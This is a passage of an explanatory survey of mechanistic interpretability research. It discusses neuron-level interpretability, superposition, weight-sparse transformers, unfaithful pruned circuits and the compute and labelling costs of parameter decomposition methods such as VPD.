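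The group also recalculated the figure for the model that Tigges and colleagues used. Including the shared expert raises the share of active neurons kept under their rule from 7.8% to about 18%. When the group ranked all active neurons together, including the shared expert's, keeping 12% was enough to stay within the 2.9% limit.

Some of the apparent selectivity of neurons in mixture-of-experts models may come from how the router sorts tokens. In two such models, each expert neuron's strongest activations were concentrated on a few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens that the router sent to its expert. When inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective, so sorting the tokens accounts for much of the selectivity in those two models. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the Goodfire model, where the choice of expert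 depends much less on the token.

### Grouping a neuron's activations by role

Tigges and colleagues classify a neuron's activations by what they do in the model, and only secondarily by how similar the activating texts are. For each activation, they trace a subcircuit, which consists of the earlier neurons that cause it and the later neurons it affects. They then group similar subcircuits into modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or had one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One neuron, for example, mainly represents Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes.

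This is a reasonable way to avoid judging a neuron only by the subject of the text, since two passages that look unrelated may lead to the same computation. However, it also changes what counts as polysemantic. A neuron with two modes needs other neurons to determine which of its meanings applies, and superposition works in the same way. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* states the standard view, that a neuron contributes to several features depending on context. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, so the disagreement is partly about how many.

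They also use random directions as baselines. A random direction mixes many neurons, so if it had as few modes as a single neuron, neurons would have no special status. Suppose each neuron fires strongly on 3% of tokens, independently of the others. A direction that mixes 50 neurons equally would include at least one strong activation on 78% of tokens. Even a neuron that combined three unrelated features would look much simpler than that direction. Comparing neurons with random directions can show that neurons are better than an arbitrary choice of units, but not that they are better than learned features or subcomponents.

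### Can a description predict what the neuron does?

To test whether the modes could be put into words, Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. A second model then used each description in several tasks. In the detection task, it predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and it was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

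Random text makes the task fairly easy, because most of it is unrelated to any particular neuron. Suppose the model misses 5% of the passages that activate the neuron and wrongly selects 5% of the others. If the neuron fires in one passage out of 100, only about 16% of the selected passages would activate it. A harder test would use passages on related subjects that don't activate the neuron.

In the simulation task, the model used the description to predict the neuron's strength on each token where it might fire strongly. Removing the neuron makes the language model's predictions worse, and replacing it with the simulated activations reversed 73% of the recoverable damage. This test is stricter than detection because it requires the right strength on individual tokens and measures the effect on the language model's predictions. But the result applies to strong activations, so it doesn't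 show that the descriptions also explain weak ones.

In a third test, the model used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture what activates the neurons. However, a description could pass this test and still miss a neuron's rare second role, because text written for the main role would be enough to activate the neuron strongly.

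### What each neuron writes

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, focuses on neurons' outputs. Each MLP neuron writes a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap interpret these vectors with a tool called the J-lens and test their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

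One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active when the model answers a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it names the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes "John" more likely. An automated description based on the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention "John".

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is direct evidence against the idea that many neurons are shared by unrelated features, because such a neuron would often need to write something for each feature. However, the count includes only meanings that the J-lens can reveal, and 1% may still be many neurons. If a model uses 100,000 neurons on a token and the rate applies to all of them, about 1,000 contribute two unrelated concepts.

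Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If the meaning of a direction changed from one layer to the next, researchers would have to interpret the residual stream separately at every layer. The consistency makes it easier to relate neurons in different layers, though it doesn't show which later neurons use the output.

Third, they find that many neurons usually have to be changed to make the model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. For example, the model might recall who wrote the fourth Gospel using separate neurons for the Bible, authors and the name John, each making the answer more likely. Someone examining the neurons could then understand how the model recalls the fact, even though no single neuron stores it.

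*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector to the model's activations changed its behavior about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviors planted by further training. The auditing study compared each neuron with its counterpart in the original model, and earlier work on narrow training showed that such a comparison can make planted behavior much easier to find.

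### Do readable neurons make a readable model?

Even if most neurons have clear labels, how they work together may remain unclear. *Media Monitor* lists several responses to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay makes the field look more advanced to the public than it is. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata has said that some people take his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

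Potts's and Hilton's objections predate the November studies, which provide more evidence that individual neurons have describable roles but don't give rules for calculating a prediction from the labels. Neurons also write to a residual stream with far fewer dimensions than there are neurons. The four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has 12,288 neurons and a 768-dimensional stream. Multiplying the neurons' output and input vectors would therefore still give interference weights between unrelated neurons, however clear each neuron's role was.

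A function can also depend on many small contributions. If 100 neurons each supply 1% of a signal, removing any one of them has almost no effect, so testing neurons one at a time could miss the function entirely. Shone and Dunlap's results on facts suggest that such a function can still be readable, because the contributing neurons may all represent related concepts. Their results don't show whether the same is true of planning, deception or other behavior that people may most want to explain.

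Attention has no neurons of this kind. The MLP's nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special role. The vector that an attention head moves between positions passes through no such function. If R is any rotation of that vector, then

W_O W_V = (W_O Rᵀ)(R W_V)

so a head with rotated coordinates does exactly the same thing, and its individual coordinates needn't mean anything. Attention accounts for about a third of the 28 million weights that VPD decomposed. Even a perfect account of the neurons would leave out how the model chooses which earlier tokens to use, and how it moves their information.

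The choice of text affects the neuron studies too. testingthewaters asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used, and suggests that an explanation should tell people more about the model's behavior than they could learn by reading the prompt. Knowing that a Colorado neuron is active in a passage about Denver adds very little. Predicting how the neuron affects the model's behavior on a random puzzle it has to learn from its prompt would be more impressive. Shone and Dunlap also note earlier research in which explanations of neurons changed with the dataset.

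### What happens to the toy model?

The claim about neurons doesn't refute the toy model of superposition. In that model, the features share a short vector h = Wx, and no nonlinear function acts on its individual numbers, so h is more like the residual stream than a layer of MLP neurons. Linsefors (2026), who also worked on VPD, argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* for expecting something like superposition in the residual stream of a typical well-trained transformer near its full capacity, but not in its MLP neurons.

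Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would produce too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. Linsefors also points out that the residual stream needs compression much more than the MLP layers do, and that VPD found fewer MLP subcomponents in use than there are MLP neurons.

The VPD figures support the last point. The four-layer model uses 9,972 subcomponents, including those in attention, and has 12,288 neurons. VPD allowed up to 26,624 subcomponents in the MLP matrices alone, so that limit doesn't explain the low count. But VPD can miss circuits or combine several into one subcomponent, so a low count doesn't rule out superposition. A subcomponent can also be spread over many neurons, which would make neurons poor units even though the model has plenty of them.

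If Linsefors is right, dictionary methods could still be useful for the residual stream. Toy models that compute more functions than they have neurons, such as the one with 100 functions and 50 neurons, would have the most doubtful relevance to language models. They would still be valid tests of whether a method can solve the problem they pose, but that problem may be uncommon in language models.

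The original toy model also leaves out the alternative that Cammarata proposes. Its invented features are independent and have no meaning, so a network that runs out of space can only drop features or pack unrelated ones together, not merge them into a more general concept. An experimenter could instead use features that fall into known families, such as kinds of car and breeds of dog, and train networks with fewer neurons than features. If Cammarata's account is right, the networks should mostly merge kinds of car with each other. If superposition is the better account, they should often combine cars with dogs, especially when the two rarely occur together.

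Researchers could run a similar experiment on natural text by training the same language model from several random seeds. Cammarata describes superposition as allowing many groupings of features that would work almost equally well, so the features that share a neuron should often change from one run to the next. Suppose 1,000 features share 500 neurons in pairs. If the pairs were random, a feature would have the same partner in a second run about once in 999 cases. Pairs that recurred much more often would suggest that those features share a neuron for some reason other than chance.

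The reason might still be that certain unrelated features rarely appear together and so are convenient to pack into one neuron. Researchers would also need to check how later neurons use the shared ones. If the features are in superposition, some later neurons should combine several shared neurons to recover one feature and ignore the others, as in the car example. Removing one of the shared neurons should then make this recovery fail in a predictable way. If researchers searched many neurons in a language model and rarely found such a circuit, Cammarata's explanation would be much more convincing.

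## Can a model be trained so that it comes apart more easily?

The methods described so far analyze models trained in the usual way. Researchers can also change the training so that the finished model has fewer connections to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers while holding nearly all of their weights at zero.

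### Keeping most weights at zero

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron reads from and writes to every number in the residual stream. In a weight-sparse transformer, each neuron connects to only a few. Suppose one neuron writes to 4 of a stream's 2,048 numbers and a later neuron reads 4 of them. If both sets were chosen at random, they would overlap less than 1% of the time. Most pairs of neurons therefore have no direct connection, not even the accidental kind that produces interference weights.

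After each training step, Gao and colleagues kept the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight could become nonzero again if a later update made it large enough. They started training with all the weights and gradually reduced the number allowed to be nonzero, usually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also set about three quarters of the activations to zero at many points in the model.

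They then looked for circuits that perform 20 simple tasks in Python code. Each task is a choice between two completions, such as a single or a double quotation mark at the end of a string. Every node in the model gets a switch. A node is a neuron, a channel (one number) inside an attention head, or a number that a block reads from the stream or writes to it. An optimizer adjusts the switches to keep both the task loss and the number of active nodes low. Nodes that are off stay at their average activation on ordinary training text. The same switches apply to every prompt and position, so the resulting circuit describes a whole task, whereas an attribution graph describes one prompt.

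The usual target was a task loss of 0.15 nats, equivalent to giving the right completion a probability of about 86%. Gao and colleagues measured a circuit's size by counting the nonzero weights between its nodes. Across a range of target losses, circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model (one without this restriction) that predicted code equally well.

### Closing quotes and counting brackets

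The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for double quotes and a negative one for single quotes. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as a key and the second's as a value. At the end of the string, the head attends to the opening quote and copies its type.

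The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the 9 used here. Only some nodes had the same meaning throughout the training text.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the earlier text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so two open brackets give 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did, even without pruning. Similarly capable dense models made the same mistake.

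The researchers chose the circuits they studied in detail for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day of work.

### The cost of sparsity

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. One reason is that graphics processors multiply large blocks of numbers at once, so scattered zeros save little computation. Gao and colleagues think even specialized hardware could not make sparse models as efficient as dense ones, and they don't expect anyone to train frontier models this way.

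In a model of a given size, allowing fewer nonzero weights gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same gives smaller circuits and better predictions, because training can place the connections in more ways. But the researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed this as a challenge in November 2026. Training on more text improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

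In its summary, the OpenAI team sets a more limited goal of a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3. The team hopes such a model would reveal patterns to look for in stronger ones.

### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

In February 2026, Jacob Drori published a replication, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*. Its two-layer models were trained on short stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same task loss. On the third, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits looked readable, but they often worked differently from the models they were taken from.

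In one test, Drori made up a rule that the model had no reason to have learned. After an opening such as "when rita went to the woods," the next word should be "when" if the name is female and "is" if it is male. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed this rule with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version, with "she" and "he", needed about 10 nodes.

One circuit for the sensible task left out how the model finds the name. In the original model, an attention head attends strongly from the end of the sentence to the name. The pruned circuit has no query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the remaining value nodes respond almost only to names. Some nodes in other circuits also changed meaning after pruning.

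A third experiment used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". During pruning, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could get the pronoun right by using the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. One original model was right 81% of the time even when both people had the same gender, so it must usually have relied on the first name. Drori pruned this model 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those 77 runs gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched, which suggests that they used the second name.

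Part of the problem seems to come from normalization, which rescales the residual stream before the model calculates its final scores. Suppose the original stream has 1 unit pointing toward the right answer and 10 units in an unrelated direction. Rescaling the stream to length 1 shrinks the useful part to about 0.1. If a pruned circuit keeps only 0.1 units of each, rescaling increases the useful part to about 0.7, even though the circuit writes only a tenth as much toward the answer. When Drori used the original model's scaling factors instead, the circuits became much larger. They also generalized better in one model but worse in another, so normalization can't explain all the errors.

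These results are strong evidence that a small circuit with a low task loss can be unfaithful. They are weaker evidence against OpenAI's circuits, because Drori set unused nodes to zero instead of to their average activations. Drori suggests that using averages might have produced circuits that were more faithful but had about 100 nodes, even for matching a pronoun to a name. Drori blames the pruning method for the unfaithful circuits and leaves open whether sparse training is promising.

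In the replies, a commenter who appears to be from the OpenAI team praised the evidence that nodes and attention patterns changed after pruning. They were surprised that setting nodes to zero gave smaller circuits, since OpenAI had generally found the opposite. Another commenter, who works on parameter decomposition, had seen similar failures and recommended letting an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to remove, which is the same kind of test that VPD uses.

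Gao and colleagues had also checked that removing a circuit from the full model ruins the model's performance on the task. This shows that the performance depends on the circuit's nodes, but not that the nodes work together in the full model as they do in the pruned circuit.

### When does a single weight matter?

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided these pruning problems by removing one weight at a time from an otherwise intact model. They asked where in ordinary text each weight matters, without first choosing a task.

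Their automated procedure sets a weight to zero and measures how much the model's prediction changes at each position. It collects the positions that account for 90% of the total change, with eight tokens of context on either side. A language model then writes short Python functions to identify these positions, such as one that checks whether the current token is "import" or "from". The procedure tests 100 candidates for each weight and keeps the best.

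To score a function, the procedure removes the weight from only some positions and measures the loss. The figures in this example are invented:

| Where the weight is removed | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2.3400 |
| Everywhere | 2.3410 |
| Only where the function says it doesn't matter | 2.3401 |
| Only where the function says it matters | 2.3409 |

Keeping the weight at the predicted positions prevents 90% of the damage, so the function's recovery is 0.9. Keeping it everywhere else prevents 10%, so the function's inverse is 0.1. The score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse, here 0.9. A function must score at least 0.75 and select at most half of all positions. Without the limit on positions, a function that selected every position would get a perfect score.

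The researchers then tested the chosen functions on new text. They sampled nonzero MLP weights from OpenAI's sparse code model, a sparse and a dense model by Drori, and Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on the Pile. The table shows the percentage of weights that passed:

| Model | Text used to write the function | One new sample | Reliably across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
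| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

According to the study's abstract, 12–31% of weights in the sparse models have a single short description, but this range doesn't match any column. A workshop version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the test on one new sample. The percentage therefore depends heavily on how strict the test is. Changing the language model that writes the functions also changed the percentage by up to about 30 percentage points, but it was higher for sparse models than for dense ones in every comparison.

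Examining single weights sometimes gives more detail than labeling the neuron. One neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Some of these matter for one-digit numbers, and others for numbers with two or three digits. Another weight helps prevent the model from closing a string too early. Functions that used only the current token could not predict where this weight mattered, and the best one scored −0.98. The best function that also used the eight previous tokens scored 0.83. Other weights may fail the test because their roles are hard to express as a short function of nearby tokens.

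The functions describe when a weight matters, but not what it does there. A weight that matters at "import" could make a particular module name more likely or less likely.

The difference between sparse and dense models may come partly from how much individual weights affect the loss. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found few dense weights that changed the loss much on their own, and a small effect is hard to distinguish from noise. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with large effects passed the strictest test. As the researchers point out, the great majority of all weights in these models have an explanation if one counts the zeros, but most of the nonzero weights still lack a reliable description.

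### Other ways to build in structure

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited how many neurons could be active instead of how many connections they had. Each MLP in their five-layer model has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight strongest stay active at each token. They trained the model on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-4. Written descriptions of its neurons were 86.6% accurate at predicting whether they would fire, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the dense one to reach that loss.

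Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, restricted where parts of the model can write. In each layer, 768 small experts each control one number in the MLP's output, so no two experts can write to the same number. The table compares this design with a dense model and an ordinary mixture-of-experts model that use similar amounts of computation per token. The readability score measures whether a description fits its own coordinate better than other coordinates:

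| Model | Loss (nats) | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.452 | 0.375 |
| Mixture of wide experts | 2.417 | 0.523 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 2.22 | 0.268 |

The new design was more readable than the dense model and had a slightly lower loss, although it stored over twice as many parameters. Its loss was about 0.2 nats higher than that of the ordinary mixture of experts. The separation applies only within one layer, since attention and later layers can mix the numbers again.

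*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, from the company Guide Labs, makes the most ambitious claim. It describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model with an extra layer between the transformer and the output. Training encourages this layer to represent the text using about 33,000 concepts that people can understand, other concepts that aren't labeled in advance, and a remainder that the concepts don't capture. Each concept adds a known amount to the score of each possible token, so a user can see which concepts contributed to an output and strengthen or weaken them.

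Guide Labs reports that these constraints reduce performance only slightly, and that the reduction did not grow as training compute increased more than a thousandfold. The company's interpretability measures improved over the same range. On average, Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute.

These are the company's own results, on measures it chose. Some of the measures, such as how accurately the model predicts concepts, are close to what the training rewards. The extra layer contains only about 4% of the model's parameters. It can show that a concept contributed to an output, but not how the rest of the transformer arrived at that concept. The layer makes Steerling-8B easier to inspect and control, but it doesn't decompose the whole model.

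### What sparse models reveal about ordinary ones

Sparse models would be more useful if their circuits also appeared in ordinary, dense models. Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models tend to predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random seeds. This is only weak evidence that sparse and dense models have similar circuits.

The researchers also trained sparse models together with bridges, small networks that translate activations between a sparse and a dense model. Training requires the combined system to predict text well when it switches from one model to the other partway through. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for double quotes to resemble its signal for single quotes, and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string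 with a single quote. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect. These experiments show that the translated signals influence the dense model, but not that the dense model computes them with the same circuit as the sparse model.

Another option is to make an existing model sparser. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) added a gate to each attention link between two tokens, then trained the model further to close as many gates as possible while keeping the loss near a chosen target. In OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, only 0.44% of the links stayed open, and the loss rose from 2.24 to 2.29. Circuits for particular tasks had up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections than in the original model.

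This model is much larger than any trained with sparse weights, and its loss rose only slightly. But the further training may have replaced the original mechanisms with simpler ones. The same may be true of the fine-tuned version of GPT-2 that Yan and colleagues built from sparse factors.

Removing weights after training doesn't necessarily simplify a model. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that pruning made the weights of a trained vision transformer more modular but its circuits slightly larger. Language models may behave differently, but the result is a reason to measure circuits directly instead of assuming that fewer weights mean simpler computations.

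### A toy model trained on text

Weight-sparse transformers fall between toy models and ordinary language models. Nobody chose their features or circuits in advance, but their training text is often unusually simple. OpenAI trained its models on Python code written by other models, including 10 billion tokens of especially simple and repetitive code. When Neuronpedia (2026) studied one of these models using ordinary Python files, many of the files contained words the model had not learned. This made its activations hard to interpret, so Neuronpedia had to simplify the files first.

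The model with eight active neurons per layer is closer to a toy model, because researchers know which neurons produce each MLP output. Korznikov and colleagues used its middle layer to compare a sparse autoencoder with a transcoder. They gave both methods the correct number of units, both in total and active at a time. On average, the similarity between a neuron's output direction and the closest learned direction was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder.

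The transcoder has nearly the same form as the MLP it imitates, which might have given it an advantage. It still led when the researchers changed how many units could be active and how the method selected them. But the known neurons cover only the MLPs. The model's attention is dense, and no one has a list of its correct parts.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the 8,192 sparse neurons. Each dense neuron combined signals from many sparse neurons, about 150 of which accounted for 80% of the total. One dense neuron responded to four unrelated patterns, including body parts and expressions of time. This shows that compression can produce polysemantic neurons even when the features come from training on text. But the dense MLP had to copy features that another network had already learned. A dense model trained from scratch might instead learn fewer,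 more general features, as Cammarata proposes.

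## What stands in the way of decomposing a larger model?

Training with sparse weights takes too much compute for frontier models, so researchers who want to understand those models will probably have to decompose models trained in the ordinary way. Even an 8-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards, is more than 100 times the size of the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. A larger model's decomposition takes more compute, is harder to tune, and has more parts to understand.

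### A network larger than the one it explains

Much of the computing cost of VPD comes from the importance network, the transformer that predicts which subcomponents the model needs at each position. It has eight layers and a width of 2,048. Its approximate size follows from its dimensions, ignoring small terms such as biases:

| Part of the importance network | Calculation | Weights (millions) |
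|---|---|---|
| Input from 24 matrices | 27,648 × 2,048 | 56.6 |
| Attention in eight layers | 8 × 4 × 2,048² | 134.2 |
| MLPs in eight layers | 8 × 2 × 2,048 × 8,192 | 268.4 |
| Output for 38,912 subcomponents | 2,048 × 38,912 | 79.7 |
| Total | | about 539 |

By this calculation, VPD trained about 540 million weights to decompose 28 million, a ratio of 19 to 1. The subcomponents add another 121 million numbers.

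Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens. The importance network has eight times as many weights as the four-layer model and was trained on a quarter as many tokens, so its training took about twice as much compute. Each step of VPD also runs the masked model four times, once with random masks and three times for the adversary.

Bushnaq and colleagues recommend making the importance network wider than the model's residual stream and between half and twice as deep as the model. If every dimension grew in proportion, a model with 7 billion weights outside its embeddings would need an importance network of about 130 billion weights at twice the model's depth, or about 60 billion at half. These are extrapolations, and a better design might need far fewer weights. Bushnaq and colleagues say they haven't studied the depth closely and suspect that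 a more sophisticated architecture would predict importances more accurately.

Cao and colleagues' method, ASPD, pairs each weight component with an activation feature and selects components with much less compute than VPD's importance network. A one-layer encoder takes the residual stream at a single position and predicts which components are active there. This allowed them to decompose all 72 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small on four GPUs, using 2 billion tokens. However, unlike VPD's network, the encoder can't use information from later layers or positions.

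### Why depth makes the adversary's job harder

Bushnaq and colleagues say that deeper models may also need more adversarial steps. A likely reason is that masks in different layers affect one another. At each step, the search estimates how slightly changing one mask alone would affect the error, but changing an early mask also changes what later layers receive.

In a deeper model, the search may need many small corrections, because the effect of a mask in a late layer can depend on masks in earlier layers, and more layers create more of these dependencies. Suppose a part in a late layer adds b × s to the output, where b is its mask and s is a signal from earlier layers. Raising b increases the output when s is +1, but decreases it if the search then changes an early mask so that s becomes −1. The search then has to update b again.

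When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they keep the number of steps times the adversary's learning rate near 2 as a rule of thumb, which allows 20 steps at a rate of 0.1 or 40 steps at 0.05. If each step moves a mask by about the learning rate, the mask can cross its range from 0 to 1 twice. Smaller steps let it settle more precisely.

Every step of the search requires a run forward and backward through the whole model. If a model with twice as many layers needed twice as many steps, the search would take four times as much compute. Cutting the search short would save compute but could miss serious faults. In the four-layer decomposition, longer searches found masks that were far more damaging.

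### Six settings for every new model

Bushnaq and colleagues usually have to adjust six settings when they apply VPD to a new model. The first three in the table typically take the most work:

| Setting | Their advice |
|---|---|
| Importance coefficient | One of the most sensitive settings, with no fixed starting value |
| Learning rate of the decomposition | Usually needs extensive tuning |
| Learning rate of the adversary | Depends on the decomposition's learning rate, and should fall as the number of steps rises |
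| Frequency coefficient | Start at half the importance coefficient |
| Number of subcomponents | Allow more than the model needs, but ideally no more than about twice as many |
| Penalty on the remainder Δ | Raise it tenfold at a time until the subcomponents nearly add up to the original weights |

For larger models, the size of the importance network and the number of adversarial steps may need adjusting too.

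The settings also depend on one another. Raising the frequency coefficient, for example, pushes the decomposition to use fewer subcomponents, so the importance coefficient may have to come down. Researchers can't judge the result early in a run either, because the number of active subcomponents starts high and keeps falling throughout training. Trying three values for each of the three most difficult settings would take 27 runs. If the ratio of decomposition compute to training compute were the same as for the four-layer model, 27 complete runs would take more than 50 times as much compute as training the model. Researchers would stop the worst runs early, but they would still need many compute-intensive trials.

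A poor result on a larger model can therefore be hard to explain. Cao and colleagues found that VPD's components were barely interpretable in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, but they had used the same importance coefficient for both models and for GPT-2 small, and had kept both learning rates at the values that worked on the four-layer model. In a further test, they adjusted the coefficient automatically during training to keep the number of active components near a target, and their conclusions didn't change. This makes a badly chosen coefficient a less likely explanation, but the learning rates could still be the cause.

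When Bushnaq and colleagues announced VPD, they called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". In their paper, they are more cautious and expect new problems to appear in larger models.

### Labelling thousands of parts

Bushnaq and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to label the 10,000 most frequently active subcomponents. For each one, the prompt gave its place in the model, how often it was active, and the input and output tokens most associated with it. It also included up to 30 randomly chosen passages of up to 41 tokens, marked with the subcomponent's importance and how strongly it responded. Gemini returned a label of about eight words and a short explanation.

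The passages for all 10,000 labels contain at most 12.3 million tokens, which is little text for a current language model to process. Checking the labels is harder. At five minutes each, a person would need about 830 hours to check the 9,972 subcomponents in use. At the same rate, checking all 442,368 components in the ASPD decomposition of GPT-2 small would take about 18 working years.

Labels need checking because some miss important roles. One subcomponent helps predict "her" in the princess sentence, but its label doesn't mention its role with object pronouns, which was the one that mattered for explaining the prediction.

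Some omissions are likely with only 30 examples. A random sample of 30 will miss a role about 21% of the time if the role accounts for 5% of the positions where a subcomponent is active, and about 55% of the time if it accounts for 2%. More examples would help with rare roles, but not with patterns that the labelling model fails to recognize, such as the position-based ones mentioned earlier.

### Tracing what the parts do together

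To explain a prediction, someone has to work out how the labeled subcomponents interact. The 150 subcomponents in the graph for "her" could form up to 11,175 pairs, and Bushnaq and colleagues traced only two paths through the graph by hand. OpenAI's much smaller circuits in sparse models each took about a working day to explain. If a complete explanation of one prediction also took a day, explaining every prediction in a 512-token passage would take about two working years.

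Explanations of similar sentences should take less time to understand, because they share parts. Someone who already understood the graph for "her" would have only 65 new subcomponents to study in the graph for "The prince lost his crown". How quickly this saving grows over more varied text is unknown.

Bushnaq and colleagues hope to automate the tracing. They also suggest training the importance network to rank subcomponents by how much they affect the output, instead of mostly sorting them into needed and unneeded. A researcher could then start with a short, approximate explanation and add detail where the question needs it.

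### Decomposing only what some text uses

Researchers can partly avoid all these obstacles by decomposing only the mechanisms a model uses on a chosen kind of text. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) develops a version of parameter decomposition for this purpose.

Running the usual method on the chosen text doesn't work well, a problem that also affected Christensen and Smith's two-sentence GPT-2 experiment. Suppose every activation on the chosen text lies along a horizontal axis. A part that reads only the horizontal direction and another that also reads the vertical direction would respond identically on that text, so training wouldn't favor the correct one, even though the two would behave differently on other text.

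Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore train on the chosen text and ordinary text together. On the chosen text, the subcomponents must reproduce the model's output even when an adversary removes any share of the remainder Δ. On ordinary text, Δ stays intact, so it can hold every mechanism that the chosen text doesn't use. The importance penalty applies to both kinds of text, which discourages subcomponents from being active unnecessarily on ordinary text.

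The first test of this method used the toy model that computes 100 functions, with only three of its inputs chosen. The method found exactly the three relevant mechanisms in the matrix leading into the neurons. It needed as few as five subcomponents per matrix instead of at least 100, and about 500 training steps instead of 2,500.

They then decomposed the parts of the four-layer language model that process CSS, the code that controls the appearance of web pages:

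| | Full decomposition | CSS only |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 100% | about 7% |
| Subcomponents in use | 9,972 | 1,638 |
| Active per position | 205 | 90 |

With only these 1,638 subcomponents running, the model's predictions on CSS had a KL divergence of about 0.6 nats from the original's. A copy that gave 55% probability to a token the original was certain of would diverge by the same amount, so this copy is far from exact. On every other language tested, the divergence was at least 2 nats, and on English text the reduced model mostly predicted "the".

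Many of the subcomponents are also used on other text, so removing all of them would worsen predictions on more than CSS. Vigouroux and Sharkey looked for subcomponents more specific to CSS and found, for example, one that is active on indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing such subcomponents made predictions worse on CSS and left predictions on the other languages unchanged.

Each subset like this one takes 7% of the compute needed to decompose the whole model, so 14 of them would take about as much as the full decomposition. The method is therefore better suited to a narrow question than to covering a model piece by piece. Separately decomposed pieces also have to fit together. Decomposing the four-layer model on "import numpy as" and "import pandas as" together gave 77 subcomponents, 69 of which closely matched subcomponents found by decomposing it on each prompt separately. This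 is encouraging, but the prompts are nearly identical, and pieces from unrelated subjects might fit together less well.

Vigouroux and Sharkey used the same two prompts to study a 12-layer model with 85 million weights outside its embeddings, three times as many as VPD decomposed. They found 248 subcomponents. Removing those specific to one prompt erased that prompt's usual completion ("np" or "pd") and barely changed predictions on other text. When they trained without ordinary text, removing individual subcomponents caused large side effects.

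The researchers also swapped the writing directions of two pairs of subcomponents picked in advance. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". The training doesn't reward subcomponents for working after such a swap, so this is good evidence that they store the two associations. Short memorized phrases are an easy case, though, and the researchers expect broader knowledge to be harder to edit.

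### What a subset leaves out

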